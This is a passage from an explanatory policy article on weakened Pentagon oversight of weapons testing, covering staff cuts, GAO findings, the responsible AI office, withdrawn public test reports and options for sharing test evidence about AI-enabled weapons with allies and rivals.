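| Authorised civilian posts | 126 in May 2025 | 30 in June 2025, then 45 in January 2026 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 in fiscal year 2024 | 173 in fiscal year 2025 |
| Operational test account | $336 million enacted for 2026 | $112 million requested for 2027 |

Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled when Hegseth signed the memo, so fewer people left than the first row suggests.

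GAO found that some programmes left the oversight list because they had finished testing, others because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because the office had decided they no longer needed its oversight. The staff cuts therefore don't explain the whole drop. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 programmes for four years before falling by 92 in the fifth, so the cuts probably contributed. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports a fall from 251 to 152, perhaps because the office issues its lists at irregular intervals.

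The remaining staff have more work, even though the office oversees fewer programmes. Before the cuts, it had 265 programmes and 126 civilian posts, or about two programmes per post. After the partial recovery, it had 173 programmes and 45 posts, or nearly four per post. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach the troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

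An officer who knows aircraft but not image classifiers could easily count a contractor's 3,000 error-free video frames as 3,000 separate trials of the armed drone, even if the frames came from only 30 passes.

As Military Times points out, GAO found a risk but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops. This is only slightly reassuring, because auditors can't easily find a shortfall that nobody documented, and a year is a short time in weapons procurement.

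The cuts also changed which subjects the office covers. It lost two directorates, including the one for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which was probably the most relevant to AI. It set up new units for cyber and space and staffed them faster than most of the rest.

The office also lost senior staff. Its deputy directors had been civilian executives with roughly the standing of a two-star general, and it replaced them with action officers who do the deputy's job on top of their own. Rank matters when an official has to tell a general that his programme's winter trial was inadequate. GAO found that the deputies' seniority had helped to persuade the services that the office was relevant to their decisions. The current director told GAO that he was trying to turn the deputy jobs into senior supervisory posts.

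The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit contractor, manages the office's central store of test data. When work on its contract stopped, the action officers lost access to the data for about two months. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they could read classified results.

The administration's proposed budget for 2027 would make recovery difficult. In its request for research and testing money, *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), the Department of War asks for two-thirds less for operational test oversight, while the total for research and testing would rise from $210 billion to $344 billion. The oversight account's share would fall from $1.60 to 33 cents of every $1,000. The services pay for most of their tests from other accounts, so these figures cover independent oversight, not all testing.

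The old office also had weaknesses. Winslow Wheeler, a former congressional budget analyst, said in Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* that its annual reports had already become much less informative than under earlier directors. Dan Grazier of the Stimson Center, a think tank, added that the military personnel who run the tests answer to the service that wants the weapon. Restoring all 126 posts would solve the workload problem but would not fix these weaknesses.

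### Weapons that take the fast route

The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets a programme skip many of the usual purchasing steps to produce a prototype or field a weapon quickly. Action officers told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law would otherwise require. Congress gave the Pentagon's test office $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110.

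Some of the other 95 or so may well be simple purchases that need little attention from Washington. But the service chooses the route and has an interest in choosing one with fewer checks.

If the army develops the hunting drone this way, Directive 3000.09 still requires it to test the drone under realistic conditions and take it to the senior review. But if the drone is not on the test office's list, the office may never approve the test plan or judge whether the trials were adequate. The three senior officials would then have to rely on the army's own account of its tests.

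The law does not explicitly include these programmes in the office's duties, and Hegseth's memo ordered the office to eliminate functions that no statute requires. Oversight of fast-route weapons could count as such a function. So could the office's role in reviewing autonomous weapons, to the extent that this role comes from a Pentagon directive rather than from Congress. GAO made no formal recommendations, but suggested that Congress consider whether it needs to explicitly require oversight of fast-route and classified programmes.

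### The case for moving faster

In his memo, Hegseth called part of the office's work "redundant" and projected savings of more than $300 million a year. He also argued that the office slowed the delivery of the best systems to the troops. He made the wider argument in a speech in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

Prolonged testing has serious drawbacks. Soldiers may die for lack of a weapon that is still being tested, and those deaths aren't recorded in test reports. Testers are blamed for a weapon's faults only if they approve it, so they have a reason to ask for another trial. For software, a long delay can also make the evidence worse, because the developer may have replaced the tested version by the time the report is ready.

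The objection about duplication also has some merit. If the contractor, the government's developmental testers and the service's operational testers all did their work honestly and well, a further review by the test office would add little besides cost.

A rough calculation shows when speed saves lives. Suppose tanks hidden near the border road kill two soldiers a month, and the armed drone would prevent these deaths. A six-month winter trial then costs 12 lives. Suppose also that if the drone has a fault in snow, it will kill four lorry drivers a month until somebody notices. If p is the chance that it has the fault and m is the number of months before anyone notices, the trial saves more lives than it costs when

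p × 4 × m > 12

| Months before anyone notices the fault | Chance of a fault above which the trial is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30 per cent |
| 5 | 60 per cent |
| 3 or fewer | Never |

The example assumes that the trial would certainly find the fault, and it counts a soldier and a lorry driver equally. It also leaves out the better option of flying the drone unarmed during the trial, so that it can warn the soldiers without attacking anyone. But it supports part of Hegseth's case, since a force that notices mistakes quickly needs less testing beforehand. Noticing them quickly takes people who collect incident reports, examine wreckage and compare the results with earlier trials, so a department that cuts these people along with testing weakens the best argument for cutting testing.

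In December 2025 GAO criticised the Pentagon's testing as out of date, finding that test policies did not consistently follow leading practices for delivering useful weapons on time. The policies for the main and fast purchasing routes largely left out one of these practices, involving testers early. An early tester might notice in the third month that the drone's training pictures contain no snow, when the developer can still add some cheaply. A tester who arrives two years later can only report a failure and delay the programme. GAO made 13 recommendations, and according to Warren's office the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August 2026.

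That is a reason to test earlier, which is different from having fewer people check the tests. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding but warned of losing independent oversight. Responsible Statecraft, which is generally critical of Pentagon spending, notes that independent assessments found operational testing does not cause undue delay or expense. The $300 million is less than 0.1 per cent of the research and testing request for 2027.

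### The AI strategy and the responsible AI office

The demand for speed is even more explicit for AI. In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that called for an "AI first" fighting force on a wartime footing. It set new development timelines and required the department to measure how new AI capabilities affect its missions, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress. It also required the Chief AI office to bring existing AI policy into line with the strategy.

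Measuring the effect on missions is good in principle because it is close to validation, but its value depends on what the department counts. If the department counts how many targets an assistant ranks in an hour, a faster assistant will score better even if more of its targets are wrong.

The Pentagon calls its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy "Responsible AI." Its 2022 plan presents trust as a way to overcome hesitation and speed up adoption. Officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division, part of the Chief AI office, was tasked with accelerating adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, while also streamlining policy barriers. Commanders are more willing to use a system that has passed a hard test, so rigorous testing can help adoption when the system works. But if the system does badly, the division has to choose between slowing adoption and lowering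 its standards.

It had very few people to make such choices. A 2023 memo authorised ten posts for responsible AI, including an AI ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026, as Oliverio also reported. Officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. The Chief AI office had already moved down a level in August 2025, when it stopped reporting to the Deputy Secretary of Defense and began reporting to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, who also has to promote new technology.

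The department's main forum for discussing these problems, the Responsible AI Working Council, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said they had been busy with other work, including the toolkit for generative AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's findings, reports that during the gap, officials from four parts of the department ran into problems that the council could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance system and struggled to find out what others were doing. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter to settle who does what or how often it meets. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished.

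GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the services and some intelligence agencies, and asked each about one use of AI. The examples ranged from automatic target recognition to AI agents. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives the main results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Has the organisation set up an oversight body in its guidance, or begun to? | 9 yes |
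| Has it taken steps to set up oversight activities in its guidance? | 7 yes |
| Has the office identified operational risks? | 6 yes, 4 no |
| Will anyone continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment? | 7 yes, 3 did not know |
| Do any of the system's requirements match the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets? | 4 said none did |

More organisations had committees than did the work those committees are supposed to oversee. The fourth row is probably the most worrying, because a commander can't ground a drone in response to an increase in false alerts unless somebody is counting them. However, "did not know" doesn't mean that nobody will monitor the system, and some of the systems may have been at an early stage when the organisations answered in the summer of 2025.

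GAO's sample of ten uses of AI is also small. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had chosen its ten at random, three out of ten would be compatible with a true share from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO warned against generalising from the survey, which is better read as a list of problems that exist somewhere in the department.

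The Pentagon agreed by email with both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing. GAO gives no deadline for the work.

### Rules that leave the buyer without evidence

An overseer with enough staff may still lack evidence to review. In GAO's survey, an Air Force respondent said that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Without those details, testers can't be sure that their test pictures weren't in the training data. For the Marine Corps, the problem was that the Pentagon's responsible AI tools were not available on its classified network. Systems that choose or rank targets usually handle classified data, so the tools may be unavailable for the systems whose mistakes are most dangerous.

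A buyer can deal with much of this in the contract by requiring the supplier to hand over a description of the training data, every earlier test result and a copy of each version. This works only if somebody thinks of it before the contract is signed. Lugo and Davis found gaps in the Pentagon's rules for buying software, so a programme manager who follows those rules could fail to ask for the evidence needed later.

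Purchasing officials could learn such things from each other, including useful contract terms on testing and data rights. But in a separate report on how agencies buy AI, GAO found that the Defense Department was one of four agencies that did not plan to collect lessons learned, because their policies did not require it. A shared file of good clauses would be one of the cheapest fixes, but it would not settle what happens when a supplier refuses them, which depends on how badly the department wants the product.

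### The end of public test reports

On July 30, 2026, the test office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. Readers now need a Common Access Card, which the Pentagon gives to its own personnel, other government staff and some contractors.

The Pentagon's explanation was that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles" of American defences. This is plausible. One report may mention that a radar has trouble in heavy rain, another may say that its replacement is two years late, and a third may list the ships that carry it. A language model could find and connect such remarks across hundreds of pages much faster than an analyst.

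This argument is a weak reason for removing the old reports, though, because any serious adversary will have copied them years ago. POGO found that anyone who knew the address could still get many of the files from the Pentagon's website on August 17, and it published its own archive. The argument is stronger for future reports, but the office could put sensitive details in a classified version, as it already does. A Pentagon official did not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the public would be able to read future reports.

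The law also requires the director to give Congress a version of the annual report that "is unclassified and does not require safeguarding or dissemination controls". POGO cites another statute that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website, and concludes that removing the links appears to break the law.

Two weeks earlier, the Pentagon had blocked publication of another overseer's work, GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter, by labelling all of it "Controlled Unclassified Information", a category for material that is not secret but that the government restricts. POGO's *The Bunker* (2026) quotes a GAO official as saying that, in two decades of F-35 reports, this had not happened to any of GAO's purchasing reviews. Under President Biden, the Pentagon had planned to use the same label for the test office's reports but dropped the plan after public criticism,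 so administrations of both parties have sought to restrict oversight reports.

### What Congress and the public can do

Congress can still read restricted reports, and it has much more power than any auditor. It can refuse money for a weapon, require a test by law or summon an official who skipped one. It has used some of this power to protect the test office. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. In a statement accompanying the 2026 appropriations act, Congress also directed the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected testing.

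Neither has worked so far. The Pentagon asked for a two-thirds cut in the next budget, and in May 2026 the 60-day report was overdue. In August, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, two senior Democrats on the armed services committees, sent Hegseth 26 questions about the office and asked for answers within two weeks, though a letter from two members does not oblige the Secretary to answer. They asked, among other things, who had calculated the $300 million in savings, how the office decides which programmes to drop, and whether weapons manufacturers had a say.

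A committee that wants to act has to choose between blunt measures. Withholding money for the hunting drone may harm soldiers who need the drone. It is usually better to get evidence by withholding money from the Secretary's own office until the overdue report arrives, because this puts pressure on the person who can produce it. The committee must still judge what it receives. Few legislators could tell that a failure rate came from tests in the wrong mix of weather, so they need a competent test office or auditor to tell them.

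Publication helps Congress indirectly, because journalists and watchdog groups compare the reports with earlier years and bring the worst findings to members who would not otherwise have read them. Defense News quotes Gabe Murphy, an analyst at the pressure group Taxpayers for Common Sense, as saying that without the reports Congress has much less information for deciding how to buy weapons. That overstates the immediate loss, since the law still entitles Congress to the reports. But a legislator who can't discuss a finding in public will have trouble persuading voters or colleagues that it matters.

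Outsiders have no access to the test range, and for AI they usually can't examine the model either. But they can compare what officials promised with what later reports say, and notice, for example, that this year's report doesn't mention a winter trial promised last year. This kind of checking costs the government almost nothing, but outsiders can't do it if the government stops publishing the reports.

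### Sharing evidence with allies

Allies have a direct interest in each other's tests. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, and similar incidents had occurred in the US Army's operational tests before the war. If British commanders had known about those results, they might have asked for different procedures or kept their aircraft further from the batteries.

An ally that plans to operate near the armed drone mainly needs to know how often the drone would mistake the ally's vehicles for the enemy's. It doesn't need to see the whole test report or the classifier. The ally could supply 300 varied pictures of its own vehicles, and the drone's owner could run the classifier on them and return the labels. If the classifier made no mistakes, the usual formula would put its error rate below about 1 per cent for similar pictures. The owner would reveal little by doing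 this.

The ally would have to trust that the owner used the version installed on the drone, and repeat the test after each update. Close allies can manage this by placing an officer in the test team. Commercial secrecy may be a bigger obstacle than military secrecy, because the supplier could object to anyone outside the contract testing its model.

### Sharing evidence with rivals

Rivals have less reason to trust each other but still have some common interests. Neither side in a crisis wants a drone to start a war by attacking an airliner or a patrol that has not crossed the border. Rivals could ease fears of such an attack by sharing information about tests, as one of what diplomats call confidence-building measures. At the Seoul summit, Hepworth proposed sharing data on AI performance for this purpose, though the value of doing so depends on what a state shares.

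| What a state could share | What a rival would learn | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Its rules for testing | Which checks officials are supposed to make | Officials may waive or ignore them |
| Its test methods | How to find similar faults in its own weapons | The methods may also help it build better weapons |
| An overall result, such as 1 false alert per 1,000 lorries | Roughly how dangerous the weapon is to civilians | The rival cannot check it |
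| Results for each condition | When the weapon is likely to fail | The rival can create those conditions on purpose |

The United States already publishes its directive, manual and guidebooks, and this has some value. A foreign official can see that the Pentagon requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons, and can ask why it waived a review. But the same official can read that the Pentagon has cut back the office that judges those tests, and will reasonably trust the rules less.

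Sharing methods seems the most promising of the four. If engineers in one country find a good way to test whether a drone recognises a surrendering crew, everyone is safer when other countries use it too. The state that shares it gives up little, because the method doesn't reveal how well its own drone did. Some methods are riskier to share. For example, a method for finding camouflage that fools a classifier can also be used to design it.

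Detailed results are much harder to share. If the army published the classifier's 60 per cent miss rate for tanks under snow-covered nets, the enemy would learn how to hide its tanks. False alerts on civilian lorries are less sensitive, because knowing about them doesn't help an enemy to hide a tank, though it could use the lorries that cause most false alerts as decoys. A state could therefore publish its overall rate of false alerts and keep the rest secret. Rivals would still wonder whether the rate was true, since every government wants others to believe that its weapons are effective and safe.

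Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent for sharing test evidence. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could exchange the data that missiles transmit during test flights, for up to five launches a year. Each side could also watch the other's launches with its own radars and satellites, and missile designs change slowly. A classifier is harder to verify because satellites can't observe it and its owner can replace it overnight with one that no tester has seen.

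Engineers could partly solve this with a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes completely. A state could deposit the hash of the version it tested, and after a disputed attack, a neutral inspector could calculate the hash of the software on a surviving drone and see whether the two match. A match would show that the drone carried the version the state had declared, without revealing how the software works. However, the state would have to let the inspector examine the drone, and the inspector would still need the test results to know whether that version was any good.
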